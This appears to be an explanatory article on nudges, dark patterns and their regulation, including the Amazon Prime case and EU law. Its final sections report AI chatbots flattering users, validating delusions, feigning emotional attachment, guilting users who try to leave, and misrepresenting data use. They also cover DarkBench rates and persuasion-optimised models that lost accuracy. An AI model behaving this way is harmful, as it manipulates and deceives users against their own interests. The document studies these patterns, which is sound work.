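# Nudges and dark patterns as precedents for manipulative and persuasive AI

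## What are nudges and dark patterns, and how much do they change what people do?

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented. Every form, shop shelf and checkout page has one, whether or not anyone planned it. One option comes first, a box starts out ticked or empty, and some choices take more clicks than others. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that such details move decisions in predictable directions, and two fields of study grew from that finding. Economists and lawyers used it to help people choose better, and called the method nudging. Web designers and computer scientists came to it later, prompted by complaints, and catalogued dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, to the designer's benefit. Researchers and lawmakers now draw on both fields when they think about AI that persuades or manipulates,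 because nudges and dark patterns have already been measured and regulated.

### Nudges and sludge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing people's economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning or taxing crisps is not.

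Their best-known example is the workplace pension. Under the older arrangement, new employees save nothing until they return a form. Under automatic enrolment, they save from the first month unless they opt out. The options and the money are the same in both cases. At one American company described in the book, about 20% of new staff had joined the plan after three months under the old arrangement, and 65% after three years. With automatic enrolment, 90% were in the plan at once, and more than 98% within three years. Inertia and the impression that the employer recommends the pre-selected option each explain part of this default effect. The effect can also leave people worse off. Many automatically enrolled workers stayed at the low contribution rate their employer had picked, including some who would otherwise have chosen a higher one.

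Thaler and Sunstein call their programme libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because it tries to leave people better off by their own judgement, and libertarian because they remain free to refuse. Opting out must take little effort or money, and a government must not adopt a nudge that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens, a test they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Thaler tightened the rules in a 2015 newspaper column: a nudge should be transparent and never misleading, opting out should take one click if possible, and there should be good reason to think that the behaviour benefits the person nudged. These are rules for good nudging. The definition of a nudge does not require it to benefit anyone, so a supermarket that stacks chocolate beside the till is also nudging.

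Sludge is a later term for friction that makes it hard for people to do what they want. Thaler popularized it in 2018 with the example of a newspaper that offered him a cheap trial subscription that would renew automatically. He could sign up in a few clicks, but to cancel he would have had to give fifteen days' notice and call an office in London during business hours.

### Dark patterns

The British designer Harry Brignull coined the phrase "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that lead people to buy or sign up for things they did not intend. He named the types and published examples, mostly from shopping and travel sites, so that users would recognise them. In "bait and switch", the user sets out to do one thing and something else happens. In 2016, for example, clicking the X on a Microsoft pop-up about upgrading to Windows 10 left the upgrade scheduled. In "confirmshaming",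 the button for declining is worded to make the user embarrassed to click it, such as "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price".

For most of the following decade, the evidence consisted of collections like Brignull's. In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) counted dark patterns on shopping websites. They started with 361,102 popular websites, used a classifier to pick out the shops, and kept those in English. Their crawler then found product pages, chose a size or colour, added items to the basket and went to the checkout, as a customer would. It covered 53,180 product pages on 11,286 sites and split them into about 13 million pieces of text. Software removed the duplicates and grouped the rest into 10,277 clusters of similar wording, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

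They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sample, and sorted them into 15 types in seven categories.

| Category | Types | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Low-stock message, high-demand message | 679 |
| Urgency | Countdown timer, limited-time message | 481 |
| Social proof | Activity message ("12 people are viewing this"), testimonials of unclear origin | 325 |
| Misdirection | Confirmshaming, visual interference, trick questions, pressured selling | 270 |
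| Obstruction | Hard to cancel | 31 |
| Sneaking | Sneak into basket, hidden costs, hidden subscription | 26 |
| Forced action | Forced enrolment | 6 |

The 11% figure is a minimum, because the crawler read only text and did not test account closure. It therefore missed patterns that work through colour or layout. Popular sites were more likely than obscure ones to have a dark pattern. Estimates depend as much on the definition of a dark pattern as on the method. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 97% of the most popular websites and apps in Europe use practices that users perceive as dark patterns.

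Mathur and colleagues also described each type by five attributes. A design is asymmetric if it makes some choices harder than others, as when "accept" is a bright button and "refuse" is on another page. It is covert if users cannot see how it affects them, deceptive if it induces a false belief, information-hiding if it obscures or delays something users need to know, and restrictive if it limits the available choices. To test for deception, the team revisited sites with timers and similar messages every four hours for five days. Through these and other checks, they found 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites. They also identified 22 outside companies that supply ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised that they could generate deceptive messages.

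### Where nudging ends and manipulation begins

A pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a laptop order and a pension plan that automatically enrols new staff both rely on the default effect, people's tendency to stick with the preselected option. Zac and colleagues distinguish nudges from dark patterns by their purpose and main beneficiary. A nudge is meant to serve people's own long-term interests, while a dark pattern is meant to benefit the seller. Two other criteria recur throughout the literature, whether the influence is hidden and how hard it is to refuse.

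Neither visibility nor ease of refusal is enough on its own to separate nudges from dark patterns. Confirmshaming is in plain view, and Mathur and colleagues class it as asymmetric but neither covert nor deceptive. The insurance box takes one click to untick, which is less effort than leaving most pension plans. The distinction therefore depends mostly on whose interests the design serves, and this is the criterion people are most likely to disagree about, because a default can serve both sides at once. A pension plan may be good for the employee and also pay high fees to the fund manager. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of 20 academic papers together with laws and regulatory materials, found no single definition of "dark pattern", only a family of related concerns. Some writers object to harm to individual users, some to harm to markets or society, and others to the loss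 of autonomy, which can occur even when the user gets a good deal.

Concerns about autonomy raise the question of what counts as manipulation, which philosophers and lawyers define in competing ways. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein calls an attempt to influence people manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision that works by finding and exploiting a vulnerability. These definitions can give different answers in cases like confirmshaming. Making users feel guilty does little to engage reflection, so it is plausibly manipulative under Sunstein's definition, but it fits poorly with the definition in *Online Manipulation* because users can see what the button is doing to them.

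Critics of nudging point out that many nudges fail both tests. Automatic enrolment works because people do not get round to thinking about their pension. It exploits this known weakness without appealing to any capacity for reflection, and hardly anybody notices it. They argue that if this is manipulation when a shop does it, it is still manipulation when an employer or a ministry does it with good intentions.

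Defenders of nudges point out that many of them, including reminders and calorie labels, give people something to think about and pass either test. They add that some default is unavoidable, since an employee who does nothing must end up either in the plan or out of it. That is true, but it is a weaker defense than it seems, because an employer can require new staff to tick yes or no. A better answer is that if a nudge still works after the designer announces it, it doesn't depend on being hidden. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 2015 with end-of-life care forms that had one option already selected. They told participants about the default, and it still shifted their choices.

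That largely answers the charge of hidden influence. It does not show that defaults pass Sunstein's own test of sufficiently engaging people's reflection, since a default that people know about may still work through inertia. Sunstein replies that "sufficiently" is a matter of degree, and that a mild failure to engage reflection can be justified if people would approve of the nudge when asked. This seems right, but it means that automatic enrolment is acceptable because it has safeguards, namely an easy way to opt out and a public defence, rather than because its psychological mechanism differs from that of the pre-ticked box.

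### How much do nudges change behaviour?

The largest attempt to estimate the average effect of nudges is a meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022), which pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies. It found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.43, conventionally a small to medium effect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages of the nudged and comparison groups, divided by the standard deviation. At 0.43, the average person in the nudged group scores higher than about two thirds of the comparison group.

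Journals prefer positive results, and a small study can only produce a statistically significant one if its estimate is large. A literature filtered this way contains too many small studies with big effects, so its average is too high. Mertens and colleagues detected this problem and called it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, called it severe and reanalysed the data. They combined several correction models, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. Some of these models estimate how likely a result is to be published given its significance, and others estimate how effect sizes grow as studies become less precise. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. A second critical reply published alongside it, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects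 of nudge interventions* by Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), reported a corrected average of −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper somewhat overstates their results. They did find good evidence that nudges that only provide information have no average effect. But for nudges that change the structure of the choice, a group that includes defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, which is too wide to settle whether they work on average. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11 and the data weakly favoured a real effect. Results also varied widely between studies in nearly every category, so some nudges may work well even where the average effect is zero. These corrections also depend on assumptions about the extent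 of publication bias, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) warns that a wrong assumption will produce a wrong estimate.

Looking at every trial, published or not, avoids this guesswork. For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained all 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test such designs for government agencies. The average nudge in academic journals raised take-up of what it promoted by 8.7 percentage points, a third more than without the nudge. In the nudge units' trials, the gain was 1.4 points, or 8%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to the kinds of nudge tried. A gain of 1.4 points is small but statistically significant, and even a smaller gain can justify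 sending a letter that reaches a million people at almost no extra cost.

The behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada think these averages mean very little, because the pooled studies have almost nothing in common beyond the label. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) applies this criticism to the 8.7-point figure. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the same nudge can be highly effective under some conditions and useless under others. The criticism is fair as far as prediction goes, since a pension provider can't use an average to predict what its own default will do. But the fall from 8.7 to 1.4 still shows how far published results overstate what an agency should expect.

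### How much do dark patterns change behaviour?

There are far fewer experiments on dark patterns. The most influential is *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), in which nearly 2,000 American adults completed a decoy survey about privacy. They were then told that, based on their answers, they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, which would be free for six months and then billed monthly unless they declined it. The control group saw two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". The mild version let people either accept, which was marked as recommended, or see "other options". Those who kept trying to decline saw a confirmshaming screen and were asked for their reasons. The aggressive version added several pages of information, each with a timer that delayed moving on, and a confusingly worded final question.

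In the control group, 11.3% took the plan, compared with 25.8% of people shown the mild version and 41.9% of those shown the aggressive one. Raising the monthly price from $2.99 to $8.99 made no discernible difference. The aggressive version made people angry, while the mild one mostly did not, which suggests that a company with a reputation to protect would do best with the mild one.

Zac and colleagues doubt that participants believed they would ever pay. They point to the participants' indifference to price and to the odd setting, in which a website claimed to have worked out the participant's billing address. In their own experiment, they showed 2,252 British adults a realistic website for an invented investment product called BeanStocks. Those who accepted the offer then had to choose an amount on a payment page. The neutral version had a red reject button that was easy to see, and the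 "false hierarchy" version differed only in making that button pale grey.

That one change raised acceptance from 48.8% to 70.5%, and the share who went on to choose an amount on the payment page from 7.9% to 15.1%. Two other designs had smaller effects. Zac and colleagues found that confirmshaming raised acceptance to 55.4% and payment to 11.3%, though the difference in payment could plausibly be chance. A "roach motel", which repeated the offer without a decline button, raised acceptance to 61.3%, but payment was 9.6%, statistically no better than with the neutral offer. They conclude that a payment step weakens dark patterns, and that people are most exposed where a site already holds their card details. That conclusion is sound for the roach motel but needs qualifying for the false hierarchy's grey button, because the payment page put off most people in every group. Of those who accepted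 the neutral offer, 16% went on to choose an amount, compared with 21% of those who accepted with the grey button. The grey button's effect shrank from 22 percentage points to 7, but people who saw it were still almost twice as likely to pay as those who saw the neutral offer.

Income and education did not affect how strongly the patterns worked, though older participants were slightly more susceptible to some. Luguri and Strahilevitz, by contrast, had found that less educated people were more vulnerable to mild patterns.

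### What the gap between the two literatures means

The last column of the table converts each pair of percentages into an approximate *d*, so that the results can be compared on one scale. It uses the usual formula, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π. The control rates for nudges are calculated from the percentage increases that DellaVigna and Linos report.

| Study | Without | With | Gain in points | Approx. *d* |
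|---|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Linos, nudge units | 17.5% | 18.9% | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| DellaVigna and Linos, academic journals | 26.0% | 34.7% | 8.7 | 0.23 |
| Zac and colleagues, grey button, payment | 7.9% | 15.1% | 7.2 | 0.40 |
| Zac and colleagues, grey button, acceptance | 48.8% | 70.5% | 21.7 | 0.51 |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz, mild | 11.3% | 25.8% | 14.5 | 0.55 |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz, aggressive | 11.3% | 41.9% | 30.6 | 0.96 |

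The evidence does not show that steering people against their interests works ten times better than steering them towards their interests. The nudge figures have been heavily corrected, while the dark-pattern figures still come from a handful of published experiments with striking results, as the nudge figures did in their early years. The outcomes also differ. Clicking a button at the end of an online survey takes almost no effort, while the nudge units were trying to get people to do things like renew a registration or turn up for an appointment.

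The two sets of numbers also average over different techniques. The nudge averages include many letters, labels and reminders, whereas dark patterns rely heavily on defaults and on making refusal tiresome, which are strong techniques whoever uses them. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) cites similar evidence from a meta-analysis of healthy-eating studies, in which making healthy food easier to reach had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics.

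The gap at least partly reflects what each designer may do. A nudge that follows Thaler and Sunstein's safeguards must leave people free to opt out, so it has no effect on those who would rather do so. The designer of a dark pattern can hide the way to opt out and combine several techniques, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did to raise acceptance from 26% to 42%. A website can also test several designs on its own customers and keep whichever sells most. Regulators therefore need to know the effects of the best-performing designs, and an average over hundreds of public-spirited trials is little guide to those.

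## How have regulators dealt with dark patterns on websites and apps?

Regulators have mostly fought dark patterns with general consumer laws that do not mention them. Whether they can punish a dark pattern therefore depends on what they can prove about the page and its likely effect on the people who saw it.

### American law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Neither test requires the FTC to prove that the company meant harm.

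A countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero fits the deception test. The unfairness test suits designs that take people's money without deceiving them. The FTC used it against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. According to the FTC, players could buy items with a single button press, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Confirmshaming fits neither test well, because a decline button worded to shame users need not mislead them, and they can still click it.

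The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online "negative option" sales, such as automatically renewing subscriptions, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to pay. Sellers must clearly disclose all material terms before they take billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and offer simple ways to stop recurring charges. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to recover consumers' losses. The FTC can still seek refunds under ROSCA, along with civil penalties if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law.

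In September 2022 FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a report on how these laws apply to interfaces. It groups dark patterns into designs that create false beliefs, hide or delay important information, lead to unauthorised charges, or undermine privacy choices. The staff's definition, quoted in the law firm Hunton's *FTC Releases Report on Dark Patterns*, includes the condition that the design "may cause harm". The report created no new duties, but it showed companies which designs the agency considered open to challenge.

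California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and consent that a company obtains through one does not count as consent. The definition depends on the design's effect, regardless of whom it benefits, so read literally it could include a well-meant default. However, it applies to consent to the use of personal data, not to sales in general.

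### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's largest dark-pattern case concerned Prime, Amazon's subscription for faster delivery and video, which cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the designs page by page. Amazon disputed the allegations, many of which quote the company's own documents.

Amazon shoppers who were not Prime members had to go through a sign-up page before they could check out. A large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and clicking it started a free trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. To refuse, they had to find a small text link such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The law firm Davis+Gilbert reported in *FTC Names Senior Executives in Suit Against Amazon* (2023) that Amazon allegedly called this "misdirection". On phones, the sign-up button was in a panel fixed over the lower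 half of the screen, so people could join without scrolling down to the sentence about automatic renewal. The final page showed an order total that left out the price of Prime and offered no way to remove Prime.

Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options, in a process Amazon named "Iliad". The button marked "End Membership" only opened this process. The following pages listed the benefits the customer would lose, proposed other payment plans and repeatedly offered to keep the membership or send a reminder. Customers who clicked one of these offers left the process still subscribed. Only one of the five options on the last page ended the membership immediately. An internal working group found that some customers left partway through, believing they had already cancelled.

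The complaint also describes several years of experiments. In 2018 Amazon staff tested a clearer sign-up page on a small share of American customers. They changed the main button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the refusal link to "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Subscriptions fell, and the Prime division ended the project. In 2019 a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced a clearer page in September 2020, saw subscriptions fall again, and returned to the old version after a meeting that December.

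Neil Lindsay, another executive, allegedly told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme Prime was and stay. This resembles the argument for enrolling people in a pension automatically, which is that inertia will keep them in something they will later be glad to have. But Amazon charged these customers for something many did not know they had joined, and then made it tedious to leave. It also could not easily have defended the design in public, which is the test Thaler and Sunstein set for governments.

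The FTC alleged that Amazon measured the success of its cancellation process, Iliad, by the number of cancellations it prevented. According to documents leaked to the news site Insider and cited in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, cancellations fell by 14% after Iliad began. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

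Days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon had argued that it disclosed the terms before customers agreed to its use of those details. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) quotes the judge's answer that the FTC's images of the checkout showed the order of events, and that no reasonable jury could find for Amazon on this point. The FTC could prove the sequence of the pages without evidence about customers' psychology. The judge left the jury to decide whether the cancellation process was "simple", because the evidence conflicted. The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, according to *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (Goodwin, 2025), so no court ruled on whether the cancellation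 process, Iliad, was legal.

Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and to set aside $1.5 billion for refunds to what the FTC estimated were 35 million customers. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2025), Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from a few points that the order itself states. The order required several changes to the design:

- Sign-up pages must have a clear way to decline, which rules out wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping".
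- The sign-up button must mention Prime, and the page must show the price and say that the subscription renews.
- Customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, by a process that is not difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

The first of these prohibits confirmshaming, which the FTC would have struggled to challenge on its own. A settlement can therefore prohibit designs that the underlying law may not cover.

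The $2.5 billion sum is very large for a consumer case, but it equals only about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, which the FTC put at $25 billion a year. The refunds cover sign-ups and failed cancellations over six years, and any unclaimed refund money goes back to Amazon. The public version of the complaint redacts Amazon's estimates of how many people joined by accident, so outsiders cannot tell whether the designs earned the company more than they cost it.

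### The click-to-cancel rule

"Simple" is a vague standard, as Judge Chun's ruling showed. In October 2024 the FTC had adopted a more concrete one, the click-to-cancel rule, which required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. The FTC had not done an adequate preliminary analysis of the rule's economic effects, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking Process* (2026).

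The decision brought back a rule from 1973 that covers only "prenotification" plans, such as book clubs that announce each month's title and send it unless the member refuses. The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026, but it published no draft rule and asked whether a new one was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The comment period ended in April, and no replacement had taken effect by early December. ROSCA still applies nationally, and some states and cities have gone further. New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

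### European law

*Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* (Lechevalier, 2024) describes the European framework as relatively precise and American lawmakers as more restrained. That is fair as a comparison of legal texts. The EU's general law on how traders treat consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD), has a blacklist of practices that are illegal in all circumstances. One is falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time, which covers a fake countdown timer. An enforcement authority has to show that the statement is false, but not that it changed anyone's decision.

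Practices outside the blacklist require more argument. The UCPD prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and it has a general test for everything else. A practice fails that test if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken. If a trader targets a particular group, the authority considers an average member of that group, and the directive gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. Because the effect only has to be likely, the authority does not have to run an experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's on every website. The EU's Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly and has held that it includes the decision to enter a shop.

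National authorities enforce the UCPD, sometimes jointly with the European Commission. In July 2022, after talks with the Commission and national authorities, Amazon agreed to let EU customers cancel Prime in two clicks. It kept the Iliad process for American customers until about April 2023. The Commission has proposed replacing the UCPD with a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proposal.

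Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from building or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed choices. The European Commission may issue guidelines on practices such as giving one choice more prominence, asking again after the user has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

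The ban is much narrower than this wording suggests. It applies to platforms that publish material for their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. It does not apply to search engines, most small platforms, or shops that sell only their own goods. Article 25 also excludes practices "covered by" the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

Lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. On one reading, the UCPD covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, so Article 25 protects mainly business users and others who are not acting as consumers. On another, the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, and Article 25 can apply to the rest. The second reading better fits a law meant to protect consumers, but Article 25 would then add little, because the UCPD's general test already prohibits most designs that distort consumers' decisions.

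On 5 December 2025, the European Commission found for the first time that a company had breached the Digital Services Act, and fined the social network X €120 million for several violations. One was that the blue checkmark beside an account's name still implied that X had verified the account, although anyone could buy the mark without an identity check. The Commission called this deceptive design because it exposed users to impersonation. It did not discuss whether the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covered the practice, even though X was selling the checkmark to its users.

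Two months earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had applied Article 25 in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Users of Facebook and Instagram could choose a feed that did not rely on profiling, but the apps later switched them back. The court found that this was a prohibited dark pattern and ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. Also in October 2025, the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the steps for reporting illegal content on both services involved dark patterns. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can contest before the Commission decides.

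Data protection authorities deal with many of the designs that Article 25 leaves out. In January 2022 the French authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

### Have the rules worked?

Authorities sometimes inspect many sites at once in what they call a sweep. The results suggest that dark patterns remain common.

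| Sweep | Sample | Share with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer authorities, published in 2023 | 399 online shops | 37% |
| International consumer protection network, 2024 | 642 subscription websites and apps | 76% |
| Global privacy enforcement network, 2024 | 1,010 websites and apps | 97% |

The sweeps differed in what they examined, so the rise from 37% to 97% does not show that dark patterns became more common. The EU authorities looked only for fake countdown timers, hidden information and interfaces that pushed people towards a particular choice. The consumer network chose subscription services, where dark patterns are especially useful to sellers. The privacy authorities counted long or complicated privacy policies, which nearly every company has. None of the samples was random, and a design could count as a dark pattern in a sweep without being illegal.

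Even a perfect count of sites with dark patterns would be weak evidence about deterrence, which depends on what companies would have done without the rules. A site counts once whether it has a slightly brighter "accept" button or a cancellation process like Iliad, so the share of sites with dark patterns could stay the same even if companies abandoned their worst designs. The share could also fall because companies had switched to methods that inspectors cannot see.

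A better test would follow the same sites before and after a rule took effect and compare them with similar sites that the rule did not cover. Amazon's cancellation process is a small example of such a comparison. European customers got the two-click version about nine months before Amazon changed the American process, which suggests that Amazon changed the process in each place only after regulators there put pressure on it. But evidence from one company cannot establish how the rules affect the thousands that no regulator has investigated.

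### What made enforcement possible

The Prime case was manageable partly because millions of people saw much the same pages. Amazon varied the design over time and tested alternatives, but many people saw each fixed version. The settlement could therefore base refund eligibility on which sign-up page people had used and how little they had used Prime. Those who had used three or fewer benefits in any twelve months after joining were due automatic refunds of up to $51, without having to prove what they had understood when they signed up.

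Anyone with an account could also take screenshots of those pages and count the clicks. The privacy group EPIC notes in *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) that it and other organisations had drawn attention to the designs more than four years before the settlement. The same evidence persuaded Judge Chun on the billing details, and officials collect it in sweeps.

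Screenshots show what a design looks like, but not how well it works or what the company knew about it. The FTC needed Amazon's test records for that. They showed that executives had seen clearer pages reduce subscriptions and had gone back to the old ones. This was valuable evidence of knowledge, which the FTC had to establish to obtain a civil penalty. The records were also hard to get. Legal Dive reported that the FTC accused Amazon of choosing search terms and employees' files that it knew would miss the most damaging documents. The FTC said it learned that documents were missing from the article based on the documents leaked to Insider.

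## What changes when the influence comes from a system that talks and adapts?

Amazon tested different sign-up pages and showed the winner to millions of people. A system that adapts can keep several versions and choose between them for each visitor. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave that name to choice architecture that software personalises and continually updates.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for every vehicle, including ambulances. If a driver ignores a turn that Google Maps suggests, the app works out a new route from the car's position and the current traffic. Yeung describes three feedback loops in such systems. The software changes what a person sees in response to their behaviour, sends data back to the company for other uses, and adjusts everyone's choices based on trends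 across the population.

A seller can gain from this even without writing a better message. Suppose customers fall into two equally large groups. Message A persuades 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, and message B persuades 10% of the first and 30% of the second. Sending either message to everyone wins 20% of customers. Software that sends A to the first group and B to the second wins 30%.

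Personalisation helps only if each group responds better to a different message. If message A worked better on both, the software would send A to everyone. The software must also be able to tell the groups apart. If it guesses a person's group correctly three times in four, it persuades 25% of people, but if it guesses at random, it persuades 20%, the same as without personalisation. Personalisation also makes inspection harder, because an official whom the software places in the first group never sees message B.

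Yeung was writing about search rankings and recommendations, which arrange material that already exists. A chatbot writes new text for each person and can answer an objection as soon as someone raises it.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

Somebody at Amazon designed each page of the Prime checkout, but a chatbot's replies come from a language model, software that learns to produce text from very large numbers of examples. Developers usually train the model further by having people rate or compare its answers. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people rate agreeable answers a little above accurate but unwelcome ones, this training pushes the chatbot towards agreement and flattery, a tendency called sycophancy.

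*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this route to sycophancy and a similar one to confident falsehoods, which arises because people also like fluent, assured answers. It cites an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable.

The same procedure works with any reaction a company can record, including whether the user keeps chatting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) deliberately applied it to changes of political opinion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the user's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. The methods that increased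 persuasiveness in their experiments also made the chatbots less accurate, although the researchers rewarded changes of opinion and did not want false claims.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Watchdog* that the chatbot had begun "excessively validating harmful or delusional user statements". Training a model on human approval can produce this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it, though the withdrawal alone does not establish that this was the cause.

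A company still decides which reactions to reward and what to test before release. Differences between platforms often reflect these decisions, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. But evidence that a company knew the effects of its decisions may be harder to find than it was in Amazon's test records. A chatbot company's records might show only that users preferred the new version.

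### Dark patterns carried over to chatbots

Joshi and colleagues started from existing lists of dark patterns, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They ended up with 37 patterns in five groups.

The first group concerns personal data. When the researchers asked Meta's chatbot to keep a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", though the company can use what people type. The second covers misleading information, including the claim by Replika, a companion app, to offer "a companion that truly cares". The third covers ways of prolonging use, such as Replika's rewards for logging in every day. The fourth is false emotional connection. An app called Cute AI pleaded with a departing user and labelled the exit button "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. The last concerns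 money and includes blurred "romantic selfies" that Replika sent to a user who could not open them.

Some of these are ordinary dark patterns in a chatbot app. ChatGPT's reminder to take a break had a large black button for continuing and plain text for leaving, much like the pale grey reject button that Zac and colleagues tested. Others have changed form. Luria told 404 Media that a suggested next step after every answer now serves the same purpose as infinite scroll.

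The taxonomy lists possible dark patterns without estimating how common they are. It includes some that the researchers had not seen in any chatbot, such as demanding payment to avoid losing something the user already has. Other examples are debatable. The researchers count it as a dark pattern when a chatbot responds to a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions, but a human decorator would also need to know them. The question can both help the user and collect data for the company, so its wording alone is not enough to tell whether it is manipulative.

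In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how readily language models produce dark patterns. They wrote prompts intended to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results. They put the 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge the 9,240 replies, with human experts checking samples.

| Category | What counts | Average rate |
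|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
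| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. These figures measure how models respond to prompts designed to elicit dark patterns, such as one that tells the chatbot it seems friendly and asks it to talk every day. The figures cannot be compared with the 11% of shopping sites on which Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns, because their crawler behaved like an ordinary customer. The judges were also imperfect. Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two judges did.

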